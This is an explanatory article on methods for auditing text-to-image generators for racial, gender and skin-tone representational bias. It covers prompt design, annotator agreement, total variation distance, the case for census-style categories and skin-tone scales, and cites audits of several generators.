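# Choosing demographic categories when auditing generated images for representational bias

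## What an audit of generated images counts

A text-to-image generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. The prompt "a lawyer" does not specify the lawyer's sex, skin colour or age, but a picture of a person usually shows all three, so the generator fills them in from patterns in its training data. One picture gives little idea of those patterns, so auditors write prompts, generate a batch of images for each one, label the people in the images by group, and compare the groups' shares with a reference distribution, the set of shares used as the standard.

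Auditors look for representational bias, a systematic pattern, intended or not, in how often or in what way a generator depicts groups of people. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, imagine a third grader who asks her school's AI platform for pictures of a lawyer and keeps getting White men, until she concludes that lawyers are not people like her. An audit can show whether a generator produces this pattern and how lopsided it is, but not how the pictures affect the child. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), which studies software that writes descriptions of pictures, makes a similar distinction. It treats stereotyping, erasing and demeaning a group as theoretical constructs that researchers can measure only through something observable. Audits of generated images usually count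 the people shown from each group.

### Who appears and how they are shown

Counting how many people from each group appear in generated images detects only some representational bias. The count would reveal a skew if 95 of 100 generated lawyers were men, but not if 50 were women and the men were arguing in court while the women smiled at the camera. In the second case, the bias is in how the generator portrays men and women.

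*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) was an early audit to separate who appears in generated images from how they are shown, calling bias in the first "representational" and bias in the second "presentational". It covered 15,300 images of 153 occupations from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Some researchers still use "representational" only for how often a group appears, as Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) did in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, a study of 1,344 images from three platforms. Women appeared less often than men when the prompt asked for a "competent person", and more often when it asked for a "warm person". Women were also shown differently, with faces that took up less of the figure than men's, more intense smiles and heads tilted further to the side.

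Generated images can be biased in how they portray people even when there is no bias in who they show. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that name the gender. A request for a woman firefighter yields a woman firefighter, so counting men and women would not reveal bias. Yet several generators showed men doing the job and women posing. To isolate this bias, the researchers started each pair of pictures from the same random noise and changed only the word "man" or "woman", so any difference in pose, gaze or held objects within a pair came from that word. They left beards and hair length out of the bias measure, since those only show that the generator followed the request. They also criticise audits that infer gender from the picture before measuring the portrayal, because this confuses who is shown with how they are shown. For instance, a labeller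 might take a tilted head as a sign of a woman and then report that women tilt their heads.

An audit of who appears in generated images cannot use this solution, because its prompts must not specify the demographic group. Someone has to label the people in the images afterwards.

### Writing prompts and generating images

A neutral prompt names no race, gender or age. For a lawyer, Mucher and colleagues use "A person who works as a lawyer", followed by a fixed request for a photorealistic, ID-style portrait of one person facing the camera with a neutral expression. The fixed part makes labelling easier, since a face in profile or in oil paint is hard to classify. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), which covers 27 generators and eight occupations, including lawyers, also asks for a fully visible face. Many of its prompts name a group, such as "Korean" or "female",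 but only those that name no group show a generator's default behaviour.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) divided 3,200 images among four neutral prompts with the same meaning, because small changes in wording might change who appears.

Batch size matters because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If a generator depicts 70% of lawyers as White in the long run, a batch of 100 images will usually contain between 61 and 79 White lawyers. With 20 images, the usual range is about 50% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use for estimating the share. With 1,000 images, it narrows to 67% to 73%.

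Auditors trade this precision against breadth. Mucher and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts on three generators. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used only seven prompts but generated 1,000 faces per prompt on each of eight generators. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday situations and generated 200 images per prompt on each of five generators.

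An audit may not count every generated image. Girrbach and colleagues dropped images with no person or with several people of different genders, keeping 2,293,295 of roughly 3.2 million. Wei and colleagues replaced every image in which their software found no face. This happened most often with prompts for a fearful person, because several generators tended to show people covering their faces with their hands. The resulting shares therefore describe only the faces that a labeller could read, although users also see the excluded images.

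### Why labelling is the weak step

Generating more images reduces sampling error but doesn't resolve uncertainty about labels. With 10,000 images of lawyers, the margin of error on the White share falls to about one percentage point either way. But an annotator (a person who labels images) who hesitated between White and Latino for a face would still hesitate, and a generated face has no real person behind it who could be asked.

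For a real person, such as a lawyer, "race" can refer to at least three different facts. Self-identification is the race she reports for herself. Perceived race is the race an observer assigns to her from her appearance. Measurable appearance covers features such as the lightness of her skin, which software can measure from a photograph without assigning her to a group. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) draws on sociological work to make finer distinctions. It separates the identity a person would describe in her own words from the box she ticks on a form, and adds "reflected race", the race she believes other people see in her. These can conflict for the same person, as in health research the paper cites, where people's self-identification differed from their medical records, interviewers' classifications and even death certificates.

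A lawyer in a generated image has no self-identification, because the lawyer isn't a real person. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to avoid identity labels altogether. Viewers will still see the figure as White or Latino, and the skin in the picture still has a colour, though lighting and shadow affect any measurement of it. The same applies to gender. Wei and colleagues treat their male and female labels as a record of how gender is "visually encoded" in the images, not as anyone's identity.

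Naming a group in the prompt does not fill this gap, because a phrase such as "a Latino lawyer" is an instruction to the generator. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), which relies on synthetic faces, makes the same point about its own ancestry labels. Such prompts still have uses. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) used 30 videos for each named group, such as "African American Woman", to measure associations in other videos. Wei and colleagues used named groups to test their labelling software, counting the group in the prompt as the right answer. Good results on such a test show that the software's labels match how the generator depicts, say, a young Asian woman, but they cannot show that the depiction is accurate.

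Perceived race also depends on who is looking. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) tried to record what an average viewer would perceive. They viewed the images themselves and disclosed that they were all women in their thirties and forties with lighter to medium skin and degrees from Western universities, though they had grown up in different parts of the world. Software also relies on human perception. FairFace, the classifier that Wei and colleagues used, was trained on photographs whose race labels were based on annotators' judgements.

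An audit's counts also depend on its category scheme, the list of groups it allows as labels and the rules for assigning them. Mucher and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assign each face to exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Wei and colleagues allowed four, with Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces grouped under "Others". Weinmann and colleagues sorted people into women and men only. Fraser and colleagues also offered "gender neutral" and an option for pictures that gave no information about gender, and they recorded skin colour instead of race. The same 100 images of lawyers would produce a different table under each scheme. A scheme can also mislead by making its categories look natural. The captioning study lists this harm as "reifying", which means presenting the link between certain looks and a social group as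 a fact of nature when it has a history and varies between cultures.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Generated images have no true label to check against, so auditors compare annotators' labels with one another. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of images that two annotators label the same way. It overstates their reliability when one label is much more common than the others, because two annotators who call nearly everyone White will agree on most images even without looking at them.

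Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. In an invented example, annotators A and B label the 100 lawyers as White or Latino.

| | B says White | B says Latino | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says White** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
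| **A says Latino** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 60 + 15 = 75 of the 100 images, so observed agreement is 0.75. If each annotator kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, both would say White with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 and both would say Latino with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. Chance agreement is therefore 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.60, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. This means that the annotators' agreement is 37.5% of the way from chance to full agreement.

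Kappa depends on the mix of faces. If A and B had each called 50 lawyers White and 50 Latino, and had again agreed on 75 images, chance agreement and kappa would both be 0.50. Generators often produce lopsided batches, so the same raw agreement can give quite different kappas for two generators.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among a fixed number greater than two. Mucher and colleagues report both, and found noticeably weaker agreement on Hispanic faces than overall. Neither statistic measures accuracy. Two annotators with the same upbringing may classify faces alike and so have a high kappa, even if other people would classify those faces differently.

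### Comparing the shares with a reference

The usual measure for the last step is the total variation distance, or TVD. Write P(x) for the share of group x among the images and Q(x) for its share in the reference distribution. Then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no group in common. It is also the fraction of images that would have to change group for the shares to match.

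Suppose the reference for the invented lawyers is 80% White and 20% Latino. By A's labels the images are 70% White and 30% Latino, so the TVD is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. By B's labels they are 75% and 25%, so the TVD is 0.05, half as much bias for the same images. A and B disagreed about 25 lawyers, but their disagreements largely cancelled out, so the White share differed by only five points. An audit that publishes shares without any measure of agreement can therefore make its labels look much more consistent than they are.

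A small TVD may also be mostly noise. If the generator's long-run shares were exactly 80 and 20 percent, batches of 100 images would still differ from the reference by a TVD of about 0.03 on average. Real audits often report much larger distances. Mucher and colleagues compared three generators with US Census figures and found average TVDs of 0.310, 0.312 and 0.452.

An audit that uses modern census figures also compares perceived race with self-identified race. As Hanna and colleagues recount, the US census moved in 1960 from interviewers' judgements of race to asking people to identify themselves. If 80 of 100 lawyers identify as White and 20 as Latino, and observers take 5 of those 20 for White, an audit of a generator that copied the profession perfectly would record 85% White and 15% Latino and report a TVD of 0.05.

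The counts also don't determine which reference to compare them with. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reserves "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for a claim about what the shares ought to be. The two common targets are equal shares and real-world shares. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues decline to say whether a generator should match that figure or show a more equal profession.

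Some audits set no target. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor", produced 79% men and 67% White people, and OpenAI said it had no single correct balance in mind. It reported Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone falls into one group and 1 when all groups are equally common, rather than distance from a target. But OpenAI also made higher entropy for gender a goal of its future work, so equal shares still served as a reference, at least for the direction of change. OpenAI's later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives no shares by gender, race or skin tone.

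### Four views of what to count

Researchers have responded to the problems with labels in four main ways. Some keep census-style groups, because published population figures and discrimination law use them, and accept that the labels record perception. Others measure skin tone instead of race, either by matching skin to a scale of colour swatches or by reading its colour from the pixels. A third group assigns no identities to the people pictured and looks for visual patterns, such as whether a generator's images of lawyers resemble its images for the prompt "White man". A fourth group lets the people depicted decide what counts as a good or bad portrayal of their own community.

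## The case for census-style race and gender categories

One reason to count familiar groups, such as White, Black, Latino, male and female, is that viewers use these groups themselves. A third grader who looks at generated images of lawyers and decides that lawyers are not like her has already sorted them by race, and probably by gender as well. Smith and colleagues point to user studies in which images changed viewers' beliefs about how common different groups are in real life. Auditors who want to know whether a generator could have this effect need to categorize the people in its images roughly as viewers would.

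People who discriminate also go by appearance. A landlord who turns away an applicant because she looks Latina doesn't know how she identifies on the census. If the concern is that generated images encourage this kind of prejudice, perceived race is the right thing to record, and it matters little that the people in them don't identify as any race.

Census-style categories are also practical because the law and official statistics use them. US federal law bans discrimination by race and sex, and Mucher and colleagues note that liability for bias usually depends on harm to a protected group. A school district that learns that a generator hardly ever shows Black people can connect this to duties it already has. A finding that the generator favours one cluster of similar faces would be less useful to the district. Government figures on jobs, places and surnames use the same groups, so auditors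 can compare the demographics of the lawyers a generator depicts with those of the country's lawyers.

People can defend census-style categories without believing that race is a biological fact. Mucher and colleagues write that race "is not defined scientifically" and use their categories to represent groups that matter politically and socially in the United States.

Auditors who use race categories have to explain why they don't use skin colour instead. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021) built *FairFace*, a collection of 108,501 face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They chose race over skin colour as the main measure because lighting alters skin colour, because skin colour varies widely within a group, and because colour has one dimension while race has several. In their photographs, skin colour did not help distinguish East Asian faces from White ones. An audit that recorded only skin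 colour could therefore miss a generator that never showed East Asian people.

### The usual lists of groups

Kärkkäinen and Joo started with six groups from the US Census Bureau. They divided Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, and separated Middle Eastern from White, because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct. They had found very few photographs of Native Americans or of Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, so they dropped those two groups, leaving seven.

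The resulting list only partly follows the census. Kärkkäinen and Joo added groups based on appearance and dropped others, including Native Americans, for lack of photographs, although the law protects Native Americans and the census counts them. Yet they themselves call the absence of major racial groups from face datasets "a strong form of discrimination", referring to Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people.

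Their labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Three workers judged each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the photograph if those workers did not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every photograph where its prediction differed from the label. The collection leaves out some of the faces that people found hardest to classify, so software trained on it learns mostly from clearer cases.

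Many audits use shorter lists. Auditors have merged groups, much as Kärkkäinen and Joo merged some of their own to test their model on datasets with fewer categories.

| List | Race groups |
|---|---|
| Census groups that FairFace started from | White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, Latino |
| FairFace | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino |
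| Mucher and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Other |
| Wei and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Others |

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* uses a different list again to write its prompts. It keeps South Asian and Middle Eastern/North African as separate groups and adds eight nationalities, such as Nigerian and Korean. The US government's categories also change over time, so "census-style" doesn't refer to a single list.

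Lists for gender are much shorter. Most audits use male and female, and some add a label such as "unclear".

### An early questionnaire

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) applied the seven FairFace groups to pictures from DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. Both generators are long out of date, but the paper's questionnaire shows how this kind of labelling works in practice.

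Three Mechanical Turk workers first said whether each image showed any people. They then ticked every gender they could see, from "Unclear", "Female" and "Male", and, unless the figures were cartoons, every age group and race. The race options were the seven FairFace groups and "Unclear". Naik and Nushi taught the workers these categories with 37 example photographs and their FairFace labels. They accepted any answer that two workers shared. If all three workers gave different answers, Naik and Nushi called the image unclear and left it out.

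The "select all that apply" question was about all the people in the image, so ticks for both White and Black could mean two people, or one person who seemed to the worker to be both. "Unclear" covered both ambiguous figures and disagreements between workers who each felt sure.

For the prompt "person", 70% of the people DALL-E 2 generated were men, while 66% of those Stable Diffusion generated were women. At least 70% of the people from each model were White. The share of women came within five percentage points of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure in only eight of 43 occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion.

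DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion nevertheless broadly reflected which jobs women do. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women in the images and their share in the workforce was 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlations were only 0.30 and 0.51 for the share of Black people, and 0.18 and 0.20 for the share of White people. The racial mix of the images therefore matched the workforce much less closely than the gender mix did. An audit could find this difference only by using the same groups as the official statistics.

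DALL-E 2 showed no Black people in 72% of the occupations. Each occupation had only 50 images, but chance would not produce this many occupations with none. Even if only 5% of a generator's figures were Black in the long run, a batch of 50 would contain none only about 8% of the time.

### Borrowing proxies from discrimination law

The University of Virginia audit by Mucher and colleagues, from November 2026, takes the legal argument for these categories much further. The audit relies on proxies, which are facts that don't mention race but correlate with it. For example, it uses the prompt "A person with the last name Kim" because the Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of people with that surname. Each prompt has its own reference distribution, so auditors don't have to choose a single fair racial mix for all images.

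The researchers used three types of prompt: "A person who works as a" followed by an occupation, "A person from" followed by a place, and "A person with the last name" followed by a surname. They wrote 50 variants of each, choosing the occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group was most heavily represented. They generated 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 each from Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell, Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. To save money they chose fast, cheap versions, so the results may not apply to the same companies' better models. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, a public web tool, lets anyone pay to run the same 15,000-image test on any generator available through the hosting service Replicate.

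The proxies are meant to solve a legal problem for public bodies such as school districts. In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the US Supreme Court described racial balancing as "patently unconstitutional". Racial balancing means adjusting who is included so that racial shares match the surrounding community's. Mucher and colleagues argue that audits which count races directly, with no neutral proxy, can look like advocacy for racial balancing. A district that required an AI company to meet set racial shares might also violate the company's freedom of speech by forcing it to send a message it had not chosen.

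They answer first that the purpose of the classification matters. They read the constitutional rule as limiting when governments can classify people by race to hand out benefits or burdens. Courts have not treated classification for an investigation the same way. Housing and employment law both accept testing for discrimination, and New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. An audit that reports the share of each racial category in a generator's images and leaves the district to decide what to do would count as an investigation.

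Courts and agencies have long experience with proxies, because people who discriminate rarely announce it. Bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of national origin discrimination, and refusing mortgages because of an applicant's neighbourhood can show racial discrimination in lending. Courts have also examined oddly shaped voting districts that make sense only as a way to separate voters by race. Mucher and colleagues contrast two free speech rulings. One went against a requirement that companies assess whether their content might harm children. In the other, a court declined to block a rule that platforms disclose how their algorithms work. They think an audit resembles the second requirement, because it involves publishing measurements and doesn't require companies to give an opinion.

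This argument supports the method better than it supports holding anyone liable. A lender who avoids a Black neighbourhood denies loans to its residents, but a generator that shows a person from Baltimore as White doesn't deny anyone a loan or a job. The housing cases therefore don't establish that the generator's maker has broken the law. Mucher and colleagues say only that their audits "arguably" fall on the permissible side of the free-speech rulings. The proxies keep race out of the prompts, but the audit still uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign a race to every face. The defence of that step rests on the distinction between investigating people and distributing things to them, and it is stronger because the faces don't belong to real people.

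### Results for Black and White faces

The table breaks down each generator's average TVD from the census figures by type of prompt.

| Generator | All prompts | Places | Occupations | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 |

The researchers picked prompts with distinctive racial makeups, so these averages don't measure distance from the US population as a whole. Results varied widely between prompts. The surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, which have clear links to particular countries, had TVDs below 0.1 on all three generators. Surnames that are more common among Black Americans, such as Charles, had much higher TVDs.

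All three generators tended to show fewer Black people than expected from the census figures, and the gap was largest for Imagen 4 Fast. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's images as Black, and the Black share was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. The shortfall was greatest for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. For "A person from Baltimore", Imagen showed far too many White people, while the other two generators did not.

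Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast both tended to show too many White people, and Imagen did so by 20% for occupations. Stable Diffusion showed too few White people and too many Asian people, including among CEOs and actors, although it showed too few Asian nail technicians. It had the highest average TVD, but TVD has no direction, so the breakdown by group is needed to see which groups were over-represented. Mucher and colleagues add that Stable Diffusion's racial mix looks more like the world's than like that of the United States.

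Racial labels also let the researchers test whether a generator depicts some groups with less variety than others. They used software to score how similar the images were, and compared scores within each racial group with scores between groups. On all three generators, images of Black people resembled one another more than images of any other group did. Imagen produced few images of Black people, so its similarity result rests on a small sample. Black people were also underrepresented relative to census figures. However, the racial labels missed differences in skin tone, which varied considerably between generators for faces with the same label.

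### What the weak Hispanic label does to the results

These findings depend on the accuracy of Gemini's labels. To check them, two people labelled a random sample of 300 images. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini, both of which are conventionally considered "substantial" agreement. But the sample included only about 100 images per generator, and both people were members of the research team.

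Agreement was much lower for Hispanic faces, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463 among the two human labellers and Gemini. When the labellers disagreed about whether a face was Hispanic, the alternative was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the human labellers labelled them White. The two human labellers also often disagreed with each other, so a better classifier would not remove the problem.

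The trouble probably lies in the category. Mucher and colleagues explain that Hispanic refers to a linguistic origin and that a Hispanic person can have any appearance. They included the group because so many Latino people live in the United States. Kärkkäinen and Joo instead treated Latino as a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance", although they note that Asian immigrants in Latin America can be Latino. The weak kappa counts against their position. The reasons for using census-style groups conflict here, because official statistics include a group that viewers can't reliably recognise.

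An invented example shows how this affects the results. Suppose 100 images for one place compare with the census as follows, and the human labellers would label as White five of the faces that Gemini labelled Hispanic.

| | Census | Gemini's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Black | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **TVD** | | **0.10** | **0.15** |

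The TVD rises by half and the excess of White people grows from 10 to 15, but the shortage of Black people stays at 10. In the real audit, 92% of the disagreements over Hispanic faces involved the labels White or Asian, so at most 8% involved Black. This problem therefore probably has little effect on the finding that all three generators showed too few Black people.

The excess of White people in Flux and Imagen images would probably be larger with human labels, because Gemini assigns some White faces to other groups. However, comparing perceived race with the census's self-identified race inflates the excess, because observers take some Hispanic people for White. It is plausible that both models overrepresent White people, but the exact size of the excess is uncertain.

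Gemini's tendency to label White faces as Hispanic could also explain part of Stable Diffusion's shortage of White people, but not much of it, because Stable Diffusion also had too few faces labelled Hispanic. The most doubtful result is Imagen's excess of Hispanic people in its images for places, since the same labelling error would produce that excess.

In the overall ranking, the gap of 0.002 between Flux and Imagen is one image in 500, which is too small to be meaningful. Stable Diffusion's average is 0.14 higher than Imagen's. At least 14 of every 100 Stable Diffusion images would have to change group to close that gap, which is more than labelling errors are likely to explain.

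### The dispute over male and female labels

Gender looks like an easier case. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), an audit of how six image generators depict hospital professions, sorted the images by hand as male or female. The researchers found no androgynous figures and all agreed on each label, even when a surgical mask hid part of the face.

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) object that databases labelling faces by gender treat visible gender expression as if it were a person's inner identity, and that categories based on biological sex erase transgender people. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, they examined 92 databases of face images. Of these, 33 labelled individual images by gender, almost always with two categories. One recorded some faces as "unsure", and another had labels for "male" and "attractive woman". Only four of the 33 described how the labels were assigned.

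Wrong labels can hurt real people. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) links misgendering to lower self-worth, depression and suicidal thoughts. It also cites research suggesting that misgendering by software can be worse than by a person, because the software seems objective and people have no way to correct it.

The standard reply is that a generated figure has no gender identity to get wrong. Girrbach and colleagues agree that researchers should let real people report their own gender, but consider it more acceptable to label generated figures because there is "no risk of misidentifying a real person". Other researchers make clear that they are labelling perceived gender rather than identity. *VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for testing how software matches pronouns to people in images, uses the term "perceived gender presentation" and the labels masculine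 and feminine. Chakraborty and colleagues ask their labelling software how a typical viewer would perceive a figure, with "indeterminate" as a third option, and state in the instructions that the answer is "not an identity claim".

This reply answers the charge of misgendering, but it is much less convincing against the charge of erasure, which is about the groups that the results leave out. Suppose one generator's 100 lawyers include 55 men, 40 women and 5 people whose gender viewers can't tell. If the auditor drops those five, the result is 58% men and 42% women. A second generator that showed 58 men, 42 women and nobody ambiguous would get the same result, although only the first showed people who didn't fit either label. Girrbach and colleagues left out images in which no one's gender was clear. Auditors could easily avoid this problem by including the "unclear" share in their published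 results.

Some researchers defend using only male and female labels because they think no other label would be useful. Girrbach and colleagues say that current generators don't produce features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender, and that labelling models rarely assign that label. When they offered "nonbinary" as a label, their model used it for only 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about one in 17,000. But this count can't show how many non-binary people the generators depicted, because non-binary people have no particular look. It mostly reflects what the labelling model associates with the word. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) also attributes its use of male and female labels to the limits of current classifiers, and acknowledges that these labels risk marginalising non-binary people. Better classifiers would help with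 androgynous figures, but they still couldn't tell from an image whether someone is non-binary.

A third label would be even less useful for counting transgender people, because a transgender woman in a picture is a woman and may look like any other. No list of visible groups can measure how often a generator shows transgender people in response to neutral prompts, so auditors who use one should not claim to cover them.

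The reply is also harder to maintain when auditors use official statistics. An auditor who says that 30% of the generated doctors look like women is describing only the images. Comparing that share with the medical workforce means comparing how figures look with how real people are counted, the same mismatch as with race. This may be a reasonable approximation, but it does connect appearance to identity, and the comparison with real populations is one of the main attractions of census-style groups.

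By naming transgender and non-binary people in prompts, auditors can learn things about their depiction that a count of male and female figures would miss. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, did this with three early generators and had annotators examine 984 images. They found nudity in 12% of the images for prompts with terms such as "transgender", significantly more than for prompts without them, such as "a woman". More than a quarter of the images for non-binary terms contained text or symbols. The generators also often gave transgender women features that people typically regard as masculine, which some transgender women may find stereotyping.

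## The case for measuring skin tone instead of race

Skin tone is visible in an image, but annotators may disagree about whether a face is Hispanic. In *DALL-EVAL*, an early set of tests for image generators, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) labelled race in the first version of their study and replaced it with skin tone in the second. Their reason was that race is a social and political concept, not a biological one, and that a person's racial identity is neither fixed nor limited to one category. Anyone who infers it from appearance is therefore likely to get it wrong.

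This argument is weaker for generated people, who have no racial identity to get wrong, but skin tone still has practical advantages. Annotators can match skin to a colour swatch without deciding where one race ends and another begins. Skin tones also have an order, unlike racial categories such as White and Latino, so two annotators who pick the fourth- and fifth-lightest swatches have almost agreed.

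### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the best-known skin scale in 1975 to predict how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet light, not to describe its colour. Doctors considered a patient's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. The scale runs from Type I, which "burns easily, never tans", to Type VI, which "never burns, tans profusely".

Fitzpatrick's scale originally had four types, and he later added Types V and VI to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. It still distinguishes light skin more finely than dark skin. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of an ethnically diverse group in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of participants. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) points out that the swatches were supposed to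 accompany written descriptions of how skin reacts to the sun. Generated people have no history of sunburn, so auditors use the six types simply as six colours.

In 2022, Google released a scale of ten skin tones, numbered from lightest to darkest. Its creator, Ellis Monk, is a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects the way people are treated. He chose the tones to cover the range of skin colours found across the Americas, with more tones for dark skin than Fitzpatrick's scale. Finer scales exist, including a chart with 36 colours, but Schumann and colleagues argue that annotators would struggle to tell so many apart.

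Neither scale specifies how far apart its tones are, so auditors who report an average Monk tone of 4.5 are assuming that each step is the same size.

### How software reads skin colour

Software can measure skin colour without annotators. The basic method is to find the skin pixels, average them, convert the average to the CIELAB colour system, and read off a few numbers. Each step can introduce errors.

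To measure skin tone, a program must first find the skin in an image. Some programs keep every pixel whose colour falls within a typical range for skin. Cho and colleagues used this method at first. When Schumann and colleagues tried it, the program included parts of the background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. Warm lighting or colour grading (a deliberate shift in an image's colours) can make a beige wall look like skin, while deep shadow or heavy make-up can make skin look like something else. Other programs locate the eyes, nose and jaw and use them to work out where the skin should be. This method depends less on colour, but the selected area still includes shadows and blusher.

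If one cheek is brightly lit and the other is in shadow, the average colour of the face matches neither. Schumann and colleagues drew boxes by hand around clear patches of skin to exclude the background, but the average colour still didn't lead to accurate Monk Skin Tone values.

CIELAB describes a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white); a* runs from green to red; and b* runs from blue to yellow. Converting to CIELAB is simple arithmetic, but yellowish skin and skin under a yellowish light can produce the same values.

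**Reading the result.** L* shows how light the skin is. The hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), shows whether it leans towards red or yellow. Many researchers instead combine lightness and yellowness in the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher ITA means lighter skin. The invented figures below show how the same face could produce different readings.

| | L* | a* | b* | Hue angle | ITA |
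|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even white light | 65 | 12 | 18 | 56° | 40° |
| Dimmer light | 55 | 10 | 15 | 56° | 18° |
| Warm colour grading | 65 | 12 | 28 | 67° | 28° |
| Blusher | 62 | 18 | 18 | 45° | 34° |

Dimmer light doesn't change the hue angle but more than halves the ITA, enough to move the face from "intermediate" to "tan" on the usual six-band scale. Warm color grading makes the skin yellower and lowers the ITA. Blusher mainly affects the hue angle.

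ITA works well under controlled lighting, where it correlates with melanin in the skin. For uncontrolled images, researchers try to estimate the lighting and remove its effect. Cho and colleagues adopted a program that does this and compared its results with those of two trained annotators on 78 images from Stable Diffusion. Their earlier method, which averaged raw colours, had a mean error of about three Monk tones. The program's mean error was 2.25 tones, and it came within one tone of the annotators only 25% of the time.

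That is a large error on a ten-tone scale. If faces were spread evenly over the ten tones, a program that answered "5" every time would be off by only 2.5 tones on average. The error also casts doubt on the main skin tone result in Cho and colleagues' study. They generated nine images for each of 252 prompts on three early generators, minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average tone was between 5.1 and 5.2 for all three and differed little between professions, and they concluded that the generators rarely showed very light or very dark skin. Compared with equal shares of all ten tones, their figures give a TVD of about 0.85, close to the 0.90 that would result if every face had the same tone. The generators may have produced mostly medium skin, but a program that rated light and dark faces too close to the middle of the scale would give the same result.

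Generated images also raise a deeper problem, because the people in them have no real skin to measure. Researchers could check a lighting correction to a photograph by measuring the person's skin with an instrument. The pixel colours in a generated image are objective, but viewers, or software imitating them, have to infer any "true" skin tone beneath the lighting or blusher.

### Two generators in 2026

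*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* applied a more elaborate version of this method to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in January 2026. Each generator produced 400 images for each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic".

To correct the lighting, software first evened out the contrast in each image's lightness, and the researcher blended the result equally with the original to limit distortion. The software then took the brightest pixels in the background as white and shifted the colours of the whole image to match. It used only the background for this step because some correction methods assume that an image's average colour should be grey, which would drain the colour from a close-up of a face.

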